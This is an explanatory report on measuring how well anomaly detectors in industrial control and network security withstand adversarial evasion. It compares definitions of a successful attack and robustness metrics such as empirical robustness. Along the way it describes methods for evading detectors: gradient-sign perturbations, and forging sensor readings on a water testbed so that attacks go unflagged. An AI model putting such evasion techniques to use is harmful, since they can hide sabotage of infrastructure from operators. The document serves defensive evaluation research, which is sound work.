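# Measuring how well anomaly detectors withstand adversarial examples

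## What an anomaly detector does and how an attacker evades it

An anomaly detector examines data as they arrive and raises an alarm when something does not look normal. Banks run detectors on card payments, companies on network traffic, and water utilities on readings from pumps, tanks and valves. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". What counts as normal depends heavily on the application. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts in each field often end up drawing the line between normal data, noise and anomalies themselves.

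Some anomalies are accidents, such as a worn bearing, while others are caused by people trying to avoid detection. A fraudster or an intruder can alter a harmful input bit by bit until the detector lets it through. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they call a detector robust if it still catches harmful inputs despite such alterations. To measure robustness, researchers can alter attacks that the detector catches, then see how many get through or how much alteration it takes. The results can be hard to interpret, because the detector may have made a mistake or the alteration may have removed whatever made the input harmful, in which case the detector is right to let it through.

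### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors compute an anomaly score, a number that rises as the input looks less normal, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies using probability. If normal behaviour follows a distribution with density p(x), high for common inputs and low for rare ones, the anomalies are the inputs with p(x) ≤ τ for some small cut-off τ. A natural score is then s(x) = −log p(x), which rises as p(x) falls. Hardly anyone knows p for a real plant or network, so the detector has to estimate it, or a substitute for it, from data. Much of what an attacker exploits is error in this estimate.

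The detector will make some mistakes wherever its threshold is set. A false alarm is a normal input that it flags, and a missed detection is an anomaly that it lets pass. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a detector whose threshold was the 99.5th percentile of the errors on its training data. About one normal moment in two hundred would exceed that threshold, and the detector then averages over a short window to reduce the effect of these moments. On a water testbed in Singapore that supplies readings from 82 sensors every second, it flagged 68% of the moments under attack and 1% of the normal ones.

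The detector therefore missed about a third of the attack time even before anyone tried to evade it. False alarms 1% of the time add up to about 14 minutes a day, which an operator may or may not tolerate. A lower threshold would catch more attacks and force an attacker to reduce the score further, but it would also increase false alarms. Because a detector that flags everything is impossible to evade, a robustness figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

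Some researchers reverse the scale. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes a network detector whose score has a minus sign, so benign traffic lies above the threshold and the attacker pushes the score up. In this report, a high score always means abnormal.

### Two kinds of system with one name

Researchers use "anomaly detector" for two kinds of system that learn from different data and go wrong in different places.

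One kind of detector learns only from normal data. The most common example is the autoencoder, a neural network that typically compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. After training on normal readings, it rebuilds normal readings well and, ideally, everything else badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between each reading and its rebuilt value, averaged over the n sensors. One-class models fit a boundary around the normal data and treat whatever falls outside as anomalous. Neither needs examples of attacks, which is an advantage in industry because, as Erba and colleagues observe, such examples are hard to collect without damaging the plant.

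The other kind is a classifier, which learns from labelled samples to separate normal data from attacks. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) uses detectors of this kind, neural networks that sort the readings of a simulated chemical plant into "normal" and seventeen types of anomaly. Ruff and colleagues would say that this is strictly a classification task, provided the labelled attacks represent all future attacks, which they rarely do. But such classifiers are so often called anomaly detectors that this report uses the term for both kinds.

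A classifier learns a boundary between normal data and the particular attacks it was trained on, so an input unlike either may fall on the normal side. A model that encloses the normal data tightly is harder to evade this way, because the attacker has to imitate normal behaviour. But learning from normal data alone does not guarantee a tight enclosure. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct a point perfectly even when it lies far from all the training data. The detector would then wrongly give that point the lowest possible anomaly score.

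A detector's training data is a safer guide to which of the two kinds it is than the label a paper gives it. Some researchers, for instance, use "semi-supervised" to mean training on normal data alone, while others use it to mean training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data.

### Altering a sample

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a detector that has already been trained. Poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, is a separate problem. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven detectors on it. An evasion attack starts from an original sample, which is harmful and flagged by the detector, and the attacker modifies it to produce an altered sample. The perturbation is the feature-by-feature difference between the two samples.

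A norm expresses the size of a perturbation as a single number. For example, a sample might have three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: pump speed 0.2, tank level 0.9 and pressure 0.5. If the attacker changes these values to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the perturbation is (0.3, −0.4, 0). The three usual norms measure it as follows.

| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | total change over all features | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 | 0.7 |
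| L2 | straight-line distance | √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) | 0.5 |
| L∞ (L-infinity) | largest change to any one feature | max(0.3, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 |

If the attacker had shifted all three features by 0.4, the L∞ norm would still be 0.4, but the L1 norm would rise to 1.2 and the L2 norm to about 0.69. Which of two perturbations counts as larger therefore depends on the norm.

A sensible choice of norm reflects how hard the alteration is for the attacker to make. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked malicious-PDF detectors that count keywords, where L1 is the number of keywords added. Erba and colleagues instead limited how many sensors the attacker could touch, a count called L0. Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed 86 papers and found that most attacks use a distance measure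 to restrict how far a sample may move. No norm reflects what the features do, so a shift of 0.4 counts the same whether it makes no difference to the plant or undoes the whole attack.

### What the attacker knows

How easily an attacker finds a good perturbation depends on their access to the detector. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its training data, model design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the detector works and can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Many attacks fall in between. Few real intruders have white-box access, but evaluators assume it to test how the detector performs in the worst case.

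Papers define "black-box" and "white-box" attackers differently. Erba and colleagues do not let their black-box attacker query the detector, reasonably arguing that a failed query might trip the alarm in a working plant. This attacker instead eavesdrops on normal traffic, trains their own autoencoder on it, and uses that network to make suspicious readings look normal. The white-box attacker knows the detector's error on every sensor and repeatedly adjusts the reading with the largest error. On the Singapore testbed, manipulating 4 of the 82 sensors in this way was enough to cut the share of attack moments detected from 68% to 12%.

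Most earlier attacks on detectors for sensor data, according to *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), are white-box attacks that use the gradient. The gradient of the anomaly score gives, for each feature, the direction and rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly. The attacker moves every feature a small step in the direction that lowers the score, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again:

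x(next) = x − η · sign(∇s(x))

where η is the step size and "sign" keeps only the direction for each feature. If the sample strays further from the original than the attacker's limit allows, the attacker pulls it back to the limit. The attack can stop as soon as the score drops below the threshold. Against an autoencoder this amounts to lowering the reconstruction error. Against a classifier the attacker lowers the loss for the label "normal", meaning the penalty that the model's output would incur if "normal" were the right answer. (Anyone coding this should watch the sign. Perales Gómez and colleagues print the step towards a target label with a plus, which on the usual definition of the loss would lead away from it.)

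### The valve that opens again

That procedure doesn't ensure that the sample stays harmful. It changes the sample in whatever direction lowers the anomaly score fastest, and those changes may remove the harmful behavior.

Perales Gómez and colleagues illustrate this with a water supply in which a valve has the value 0 when fully closed and 1 when fully open. An attacker closes the valve to cut off a district, and the detector flags it. The attacker then perturbs the sample to evade the detector. A modest change to a few features may be enough for the detector to let the sample pass while the valve stays shut, so the district has no water and nobody gets an alarm. Alternatively, the perturbation may grow until the valve's value reaches 1. The detector lets this sample pass too, but the water is running and there is nothing to detect. A conventional evaluation counts both as successful attacks.

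If the evaluator counts successes, the second sample makes the detector look weaker than it is. But if the evaluator averages perturbation sizes, as the common measure empirical robustness does, the same sample can make the detector look stronger, because samples that have actually become normal tend to have been changed a lot.

Atif and Ali (2026) found something close to the valve example in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*. They compared two classifiers on records of network connections: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a version of the language model RoBERTa, which reads each record as text. Without using gradients, they moved each of 15,000 attack records in a straight line towards the average benign record, by a fraction ε of the distance. At ε = 1, every record matches the benign average in all 23 features that the attack may change (another 6 stay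 fixed). XGBoost then flagged none of the records, while RoBERTa flagged all of them.

XGBoost missed every attack in this test and RoBERTa caught them all, but Atif and Ali rightly base no claim on that result, because the records were all identical and the test came down to one decision repeated 15,000 times. Also, a record with average benign values in nearly every feature is probably not much of an attack any more, so XGBoost may have been correct and RoBERTa may have raised 15,000 false alarms. The same doubt applies below ε = 1. Atif and Ali treat results up to ε = 0.7 as valid, and their constraints exclude impossible records such as those with negative byte counts, but that does not establish whether an attack moved 70% of the way to benign still works.

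Researchers who study image classifiers can mostly ignore this. If every pixel in a photograph of a cat changes very slightly, the photograph still shows a cat, and anyone can confirm it by looking. In the standard case, as NIST describes it, the model changes its answer while people still recognise the original class. A tight limit on the perturbation therefore makes it reasonable to presume that the true class has not changed. That presumption weakens as the limit loosens. When Biggio and colleagues pushed a handwritten "3" towards the class "7", using a generous limit and an extra term that drew the image towards genuine sevens, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

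People usually can't check altered network traffic or sensor readings at a glance, as they can with images. Bunzel and Siwakoti point out that an altered network attack has to obey the communication protocol and keep its malicious function, whereas an altered image mainly has to look the same. Biggio and colleagues similarly note that a malicious PDF file that no longer contains a working exploit is useless to the attacker, even if it evades the detector.

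Not every evasion attack has this problem. In the attacks of Erba and colleagues, the intruder disrupts the physical process and separately forges the readings that reach the detector. The intruder can report that a valve is open while it stays shut, and the district still has no water however normal the readings look. A perturbation can therefore undo the harm only if the altered feature controls the valve rather than reporting its state. A dataset can contain both kinds of feature. The simulated chemical plant that Perales Gómez and colleagues use has 52 features, made up of 41 measurements and 11 variables set by the plant's operators or controllers, and their attack alters all of them at once.

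## Which altered samples count as successful attacks

A conventional evaluation counts the reopened valve as a successful attack because it considers only the detector's output. Several research groups have proposed definitions that also consider what the altered sample really is. These definitions can give very different figures for the same detector and even reverse the ranking of two detectors, so an evaluator should choose one before running any attack.

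### Three definitions of success

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions they found in the literature. Write x for the original sample and x′ for the altered one, h for the detector's answer and c for the true class. Every definition starts from h(x′), the detector's answer on the altered sample, and they differ in what they compare it with:

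- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The detector's answer differs from the one it gave on the original.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer is wrong for the original's true class.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered sample's own true class.

All three definitions give the same result if the detector classified the original correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true class. In anomaly detection, the evaluator can guarantee the first condition by starting only from harmful samples that the detector catches. If the detector can output only "normal" or "anomalous", prediction change and corrupted instance then both count an attack as successful when the output becomes "normal". The valve example fails the second condition because the true class changes when the water starts to run.

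When a detector distinguishes several types of anomaly, an attack can change the predicted type while the detector still flags the sample as anomalous. Perales Gómez and colleagues don't consider this a problem, since the sample still can't reach the industrial device unnoticed, and they recommend attacks that specifically target the class "normal". An evaluator who uses an untargeted attack and counts every changed prediction as a success will include some samples that the detector still flagged.

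The error-region definition handles the valve correctly. Once the water is running, the true class is normal and the detector classifies it as normal, so there is no error. The definition also gives a sensible result for a perfect detector. Diochnos and colleagues assign it infinite robustness because no perturbation can make it wrong. Under the other two definitions, a perfect detector can look fragile because its output changes whenever an attack crosses the true boundary.

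The error region is slightly too wide for judging an intruder's success, though. Suppose the intruder opens the valve fully, which undoes the attack, and the detector still raises the alarm. The detector is wrong about the altered sample, so this counts as a success even though the intruder has been caught. Requiring the detector's answer to differ from both the original sample's class and the altered sample's class excludes this case. It leaves only samples that are still anomalous but that the detector calls normal.

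Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) proposed a definition of this stricter kind in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. A perturbation within the size limit counts only if the classifier was right about the original, a reference judge puts both samples in the same class, and the classifier gets the altered one wrong. For images, the judge is human vision. They were responding to earlier work suggesting that a classifier could not be both accurate and robust, although people seem to manage both when they look at pictures. Suggala and colleagues traced the conflict to the older definition. If two nearby points have different true classes, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them, and this counts as fragility under the older definition. They proved that the conflict disappears under their definition when the reference judge is the best possible classifier.

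A more recent version, by Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, adds that the altered input must lie inside the domain on which the classifier has to work. If the classifier already gets the original input wrong, this version counts a perturbation of zero as adversarial, whereas Suggala and colleagues exclude such cases as standard errors. This would make a large difference for the detector on the Singapore testbed, which misses much of the attack time even without evasion. Excluding these cases seems better for measuring robustness, as long as the evaluator also reports the ordinary detection rate.

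Diochnos and colleagues also measured how much the definitions can differ on a toy problem. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and its true class is positive if every bit on a hidden list is 1. The learning algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a bit from the rule whenever a positive example has a 0 there. With 20 bits on the hidden list, only about one input in a million is positive, so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one and the algorithm keeps its starting rule.

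An attacker has to turn every 0 into a 1 to change that rule's output, which takes about 50 flips on average. But flipping only the ten or so zeros on the hidden list makes the rule wrong, because the input is then truly positive and the rule still labels it negative. Robustness measured by prediction change is therefore about five times as high as robustness measured by the error region. If "positive" meant harmful, this rule would be a detector that requires 100 signs of trouble when 20 are enough, and prediction change would make it look very robust.

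### Small perturbations that change the true class

Evaluators usually limit the size of the perturbation to keep the true class fixed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested these limits on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that they are often too loose. In one case, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

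Their method takes an image, finds the image of a different digit that matches it most closely after small rotations and shifts, and copies over parts of the difference. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When the method kept the number of changed pixels low, it succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average in the successful ones. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 37%. One of the researchers altered 50 images by hand under the same limit and succeeded on 88% of them.

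They then tried these images on a model that provably gives the correct digit for 87% of the test images, as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, the model's answer matched the original digit 96% of the time, which would count as excellent robustness by the usual measure. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images, and on only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer will stay the same even when it should change.

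Models built to resist perturbations did worse here than an ordinary network. Among the images whose digit had really changed under the 0.4 limit, the ordinary network's labels matched people's on 51%, and those of the five resistant models matched on between 8% and 27%, though some of these models were designed for other kinds or sizes of perturbation. An anomaly detector can go wrong in the same way if its developers reward it for still flagging every slightly altered attack, because this trains it to raise false alarms on those that have become harmless.

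A better norm would help, but Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing a perfect one is, in general, as hard as solving the classification problem itself. A perfect norm would place each input closer to every input of its own class than to any input of another class, so anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding the nearest labelled example.

Muthukumar and colleagues partially improve the measure by making it depend on the direction of the change. They use the training data to estimate which directions lead from an input towards other classes, and treat movement in those directions as more threatening. Heavy blur or noise can then be rated as less of a threat than an equally large step towards another class. The idea probably transfers less easily to anomaly detection, because an evasion attack deliberately pushes a sample towards "normal", and the direction that lowers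 the anomaly score may often be the one that removes the harm.

### Sorting the outcomes

Three tests are enough to sort the altered samples: whether the detector classifies the sample as normal, whether the sample is valid, and whether it is still harmful. A sample is valid if it could exist in the real system. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of network packets, which have to obey the TCP/IP protocol. An invalid sample can't do any harm, so the third test applies only to valid samples.

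| Detector calls it normal? | Valid? | Still harmful? | Outcome | A success if the alarm stopping is enough? | A success under the error-region definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Truly adversarial sample | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Neutralised sample | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | – | Evading but invalid sample | Yes | No true class to compare |
| No | Yes | Yes | Failed attack, correctly detected | No | No |
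| No | Yes | No | False alarm on a harmless sample | No | Yes |
| No | No | – | Failed attack, invalid sample | No | No true class to compare |

The samples in the top three rows all evade the detector, so an evaluator who checks only whether it raised an alarm will count them all as successful attacks. Only the truly adversarial samples should count against the detector, because it was right to pass the neutralised ones and the invalid ones will never reach it in practice. The false alarm in the fifth row is a mistake, but it belongs in the false-alarm rate because the intruder gains nothing from it.

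### The distance to evasion and the distance to harm

The same distinction applies to perturbation size. For an original sample x, there are two distances an evaluator might want to know:

evasion distance = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the detector calls x + δ normal

harmful evasion distance = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the detector calls x + δ normal and x + δ is valid and still harmful

The harmful evasion distance is always at least as large as the evasion distance, because it is the minimum over a subset of the perturbations that evade the detector. If the detector catches every harmful point, that subset is empty and the harmful evasion distance is infinite by convention, as in the result of Diochnos and colleagues for a perfect classifier.

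A single-feature example shows how much this matters. Suppose a pressure reading is harmful above 3 and harmless at 3 or below, and the attacker starts from a reading of 5. The table compares three detectors that differ only in their alarm threshold.

| Alarm sounds above | Evasion distance from 5 | Reading after evasion | Harmful evasion distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4, still harmful | 1 |
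| 3 | 2 | 3, harmless | infinite |
| 2 | 3 | 2, harmless | infinite |

With the threshold at 4, the attacker can stop the alarm by lowering the pressure by 1, which leaves it at a dangerous level. No attack can succeed with the threshold at 2, because the alarm stops only when the pressure is well inside the safe range. The evasion distances are 1 and 3, so a reader who sees only those numbers could wrongly conclude that an attack at the lower threshold is possible but three times as hard.

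It also ranks the detector with its threshold at 2 above the one with its threshold at 3, although the detector at 3 is perfect and the one at 2 raises false alarms for every reading between 2 and 3. A threshold of 0 would score even better. Comparing detectors by evasion distance alone therefore rewards false alarms.

In this example the harmful evasion distance either equals the evasion distance or is infinite, but it can fall in between if the detector has a blind spot. Suppose the alarm sounds above 2 but stays silent between 9 and 10, perhaps because the detector is an autoencoder that happens to reconstruct those readings well. From 5, the nearest evading sample is at 2, a distance of 3, and it is harmless. The nearest truly adversarial sample is at 9, a distance of 4. An attack that stops at the first evading sample it finds may stop at 2 and miss the blind spot. If the evaluator then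 discards that sample as neutralised, they will have no successful attacks left and could wrongly conclude that none exist.

Ideally, an evaluator would measure the harmful evasion distance, but this requires knowing which altered samples are harmful, and for most real systems nobody has a complete list. Diochnos and colleagues sensibly keep the definition separate from the methods for approximating it. An evaluator who can compute only the evasion distance can still report it, as long as they don't present it as the distance to a harmful attack.

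### Samples that fit neither distribution

Whether an altered sample is still harmful is harder to judge when it resembles neither normal operation nor any known attack. Perales Gómez and colleagues illustrated this case in 2022 with a diagram of two clouds, one of normal samples and one of anomalous samples. An altered sample that the detector classifies as normal may still lie in the anomalous cloud, may have moved into the normal cloud, or may lie between the two. The researchers called the in-between samples truly adversarial, and their procedure accordingly discards a sample only if most of a set of additional models classify it as normal.

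A year later, largely the same group took the opposite view. In *AASI*, Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2023) use almost the same diagram but count only the sample in the anomalous cloud as a successful attack. They group the in-between sample with the one that has become normal, saying that both "lose their abnormal behavior". Their procedure does not fully apply this distinction, because it checks samples with a model that has only two classes, normal and abnormal, and must assign an in-between sample to one of them.

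The 2022 choice fits the purpose of an anomaly detector better. Under the probability-based definition of Ruff and colleagues, an in-between sample is an anomaly because it is rare in normal operation, and a detector that accepts it as normal has made a mistake. The anomalous cloud also contains only recorded or simulated attacks, so under the 2023 definition, a new kind of attack that damages the plant might not count as successful because it doesn't resemble them.

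One argument for the 2023 choice is that unusual behaviour is often harmless. If an attacker tries to cut off a district's water but only half closes a valve that is normally open, the upper floors may have low pressure, or residents may notice nothing. It would be odd to call this a complete success without evidence that the supply suffered. Counting every in-between sample can fill the results with attacks that have no effect.

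Whether an altered sample counts depends on its effect on the plant, which can't be determined from either cloud. If the evaluator can simulate the half-closed valve, they should use the simulated effect to decide. Otherwise, it seems best to count the in-between samples separately and report the result both with and without them. Tramèr and colleagues similarly allow a separate "garbage class" for images of digits that people can't label, and they don't count an image in that class as having changed into another digit.

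### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may also do the opposite and alter normal samples so that the detector raises an alarm. After enough false alarms, operators may ignore the detector or switch it off. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) studies both kinds of attack on detectors that flag inputs unlike a model's training data, and observes that researchers had paid little attention to defending against both at once.

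An altered normal sample likewise counts as a successful attack only if it is still normal, because if the alteration has made it dangerous, the alarm is correct. In the pressure example, with the threshold at 2, an attacker can set off a false alarm by raising a normal reading of 1 by slightly more than 1, even though no one can evade this detector. With the threshold at 4, the detector is easy to evade, but a false alarm is impossible because the pressure becomes harmful at 3, before the alarm sounds. Only a threshold of exactly 3 withstands both evasion and false-alarm attacks.

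Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is closely related to anomaly detection, and its adversarial results are easy to misread. An OOD detector typically works alongside a classifier and flags inputs from a different distribution than the classifier's training data. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) distinguishes two goals. Robust OOD detection aims to keep telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones even after an attacker alters them to deceive the detector. Unified robustness aims to protect the model against both adversarial attacks and unfamiliar inputs with a single approach.

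*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) requires a perturbation to preserve the input's meaning, so that the original and the altered input are either both in-distribution or both out of it. This definition excludes neutralised samples. It is workable for photographs, but for sensor readings or network traffic it would leave the whole problem unsolved, because the evaluator still has to find out whether a given alteration meets the condition.

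Lorenz and colleagues attacked the image classifier and then checked whether 16 OOD detectors flagged the altered images. One of the measures they report is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image as more abnormal than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. In one test, they used a strong gradient attack on a common classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6%, which means they almost always scored the attacked images as less abnormal than the clean ones. Two detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance, a statistical distance, scored above 95% in the same test.

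These figures show that most of the detectors are poor at protecting a classifier. They don't show how easily an attacker could get an unfamiliar input past a detector, because the attack started from familiar images and never targeted the detector. Under the definition that Lorenz and colleagues adopt, a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still in-distribution, so a detector that accepts it is correct, even if the classifier now mislabels the cat.

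## Measuring the size of the change an attacker needs

An evasion distance describes one sample, so researchers assess a whole detector by attacking many samples and averaging the sizes of the perturbations. A larger average should mean a more robust detector, because an attacker has to change samples more to evade it. But researchers use several versions of this average, sometimes under the same name, and these versions can give very different figures for the same attack on the same detector.

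### The average smallest perturbation

The simplest version averages the smallest perturbation that changes the detector's answer. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) counts it among the original definitions of adversarial robustness, and Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, trace it to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. If xᵢ is the i-th of n original samples and δᵢ is its smallest such perturbation, then

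average size = (1/n) · Σ ‖δᵢ‖, over all n attacked samples

Rauber and colleagues let the user choose the norm. Their software, which attacks models and measures the result, first divides each feature by its allowed range, so a change from one end of the range to the other always counts as 1.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept either the mean or the median of the smallest perturbation sizes across samples. The median is more useful when some attacks fail, because the smallest perturbation for those samples is unknown. If an evaluator treats it as infinite, the mean becomes infinite too, but the median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail.

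Carlini and colleagues also let the evaluator specify which altered samples count as adversarial. If the evaluator counts every sample that the detector classifies as normal, the formula averages the evasion distance. If the evaluator counts only those that are valid and still harmful, it averages the harmful evasion distance. The evaluator can therefore use the formula without including neutralised samples.

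Standard advice from Carlini and colleagues is to run at least one attack with no limit on the perturbation. Such an attack should eventually succeed on every input, if necessary by turning it into a genuine member of the other class. They consider the mean or median distance the most useful single number to report for it. For an image classifier, this is a sensible check that the attack works. For an anomaly detector, a genuine member of the other class is a harmless sample, so unless the evaluator checks that the altered samples are still harmful, the reported distance may reflect changes that removed the harm.

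For most detectors, nobody can compute the smallest perturbation exactly. Rauber and colleagues call finding it "close to impossible in any practical setting", so evaluators use the smallest one their attack found, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. The CLEVER score instead estimates a lower bound. In the formulas below, δᵢ is the attack's final perturbation.

### Dividing by the size of the original sample

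A perturbation of size 2 is large for a sample of size 4 and small for one of size 400. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, therefore divided each perturbation by the size of the original image:

average relative size = (1/n) · Σ ‖δᵢ‖₂ / ‖xᵢ‖₂, over all n attacked samples

The subscript 2 stands for the L2 norm, and the result is a mean. It was 0.2 for one network that reads handwritten digits, so the average perturbation was a fifth as large as the image. For GoogLeNet, which classifies photographs, it was 0.0019. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured both the perturbation and the image with the L∞ norm, which gave 0.10 for the digit network.

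DeepFool is an attack designed to find small perturbations. Suppose the detector's score is a weighted sum of the features, and f(x) is the score minus the threshold. The smallest perturbation that stops the alarm then has an L2 size of |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, where w is the list of weights. This is the straight-line distance from x to the boundary. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so DeepFool treats the network as a weighted sum near the current point, moves to where the boundary would be, and repeats this until the class changes. That usually took fewer than three rounds. The attack then enlarges the perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, but its results are probably close.

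This average covers the whole test set, including images that the network misclassified before any attack. One of the photograph classifiers got 42.6% of the images wrong, and for those the formula measures the change needed to turn a wrong answer into a different one, possibly the right one. If an evaluator applied the formula unchanged to an anomaly detector's test set, the average would mix three quantities: the change needed to hide a detected attack, the change needed to trigger a false alarm on a normal sample, and the change needed to make the detector notice an attack it had missed. Only the first concerns evasion, which is another reason to start only from harmful samples that the detector catches.

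The average perturbation size can also include failed attacks. DeepFool continues until the class changes, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed length. They chose the shortest step that made the network misclassify 90% of the data, so the figures for that method include perturbations that did not cause a misclassification.

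### Averaging only over successful attacks

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper on IBM's software library for attacking and defending models, gives the relative measure the name empirical robustness (ER) and restricts it to successes:

ER = (1/m) · Σ ‖δᵢ‖ₚ / ‖xᵢ‖ₚ, over the m samples whose predicted class changed

The attack in this definition is untargeted, so any change of class counts. The result is a mean, and p is the norm the attack used. According to the library's current documentation, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics*, the user has to name the attack. The library takes the norm from the attack's settings if they include one, and otherwise uses L2. Two people can therefore both report "ER" from the same library with different attacks and norms.

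The toolbox's developers describe ER as equivalent to the average smallest perturbation, but this holds only if the attack finds the smallest successful perturbation for every sample. *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Dong and colleagues, 2018) points out that a similar measure fails when an attack moves every feature by a fixed amount ε. The perturbations then always have an L∞ size of ε, so their average is ε for any model. Rauber and colleagues' software avoids this by searching for the shortest step that works on each sample.

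Perales Gómez and colleagues adapted ER to anomaly detectors. They target the attack at the class "normal", and then average only over the samples that their harm check, a vote among additional classifiers, leaves in place:

filtered ER = (1/k) · Σ ‖δᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖, over the k truly adversarial samples

"Filtered ER" is this report's name for the measure, which was originally also called ER. Its formula is a mean, but the reported figures are medians: 1.110 for a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sensor readings, and 0.601 for an LSTM, which processes the readings one time step at a time. Both figures exclude samples on which the attack failed, about a quarter for the convolutional network and a third for the LSTM.

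Perales Gómez and colleagues interpret 1.110 as a perturbation of about 111% of the original sample. They had rescaled every feature to average zero in the training data, so ‖xᵢ‖ is the sample's distance from the training average. A relative size above 1 therefore means that the perturbation moved the sample further than its original distance from that average, which is a large change for a sample that is supposed to remain the same attack.

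The paper doesn't name the norm, but L2 seems more likely than L∞. The attack takes at most 100 steps of 0.005, so no feature can move by more than 0.5 standard deviations. Each sample contains 260 values (52 features at 5 time steps). Under the L∞ norm, a relative size of 1.11 would require all 260 original values to lie within about 0.45 standard deviations of their averages, which is hard to believe for half of the anomalies. The paper also uses L2 for the CLEVER scores it computes for comparison.

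The same cap helps explain why they reported medians. They left "extremely large values" out of their plot of the results, and a few such values can dominate a mean. Since no feature could move far, these values must come from original samples very close to the training average, where the formula divides by a number near zero.

Perales Gómez and colleagues write that both detectors look about twice as robust without the filter. This is a surprisingly large effect if all the figures are medians, because the filter removed only about 10% of the evading samples for the LSTM and 15% for the convolutional network. Even if the 10% removed for the LSTM were the largest values, the new median would be the old 45th percentile, which is rarely half of the 50th. Removing those values could easily halve a mean, so anyone comparing a filtered figure with an unfiltered one should check that both use the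 same kind of average.

### The same five samples under each formula

In an invented example, a detector monitors two features, each expressed as a deviation from its normal value, and the plant suffers harm whenever either deviates by more than 2. An attacker with an L2 perturbation budget of 12 starts from five harmful samples that the detector catches.

| Sample | Original | Altered | ‖x‖₂ | ‖δ‖₂ | Relative size | Outcome |
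|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | (6, 7) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Truly adversarial |
| B | (−6, 8) | (−6, 6) | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | Truly adversarial |
| C | (−4, −3) | (−4, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | Truly adversarial |
| D | (8, −6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | Neutralised |
| E | (0, −20) | (0, −8) | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | Attack failed |

The attack on E used up the budget, and the detector still raised the alarm. The first two rows below use E's final perturbation because no better value was available.

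| Measure | Samples included | Calculation of the mean | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size | A to E | (1 + 2 + 3 + 9 + 12) / 5 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Average relative size | A to E | (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 5 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| ER | A to D | (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Filtered ER | A to C | (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 | 0.30 | 0.2 |

The relative figures range from 0.2 to 0.6, although the detector and the attack are the same throughout. The neutralised sample alone raises ER from 0.30 to 0.45. It contributes half of the total because the attacker had to move it almost all the way back to normal operation.

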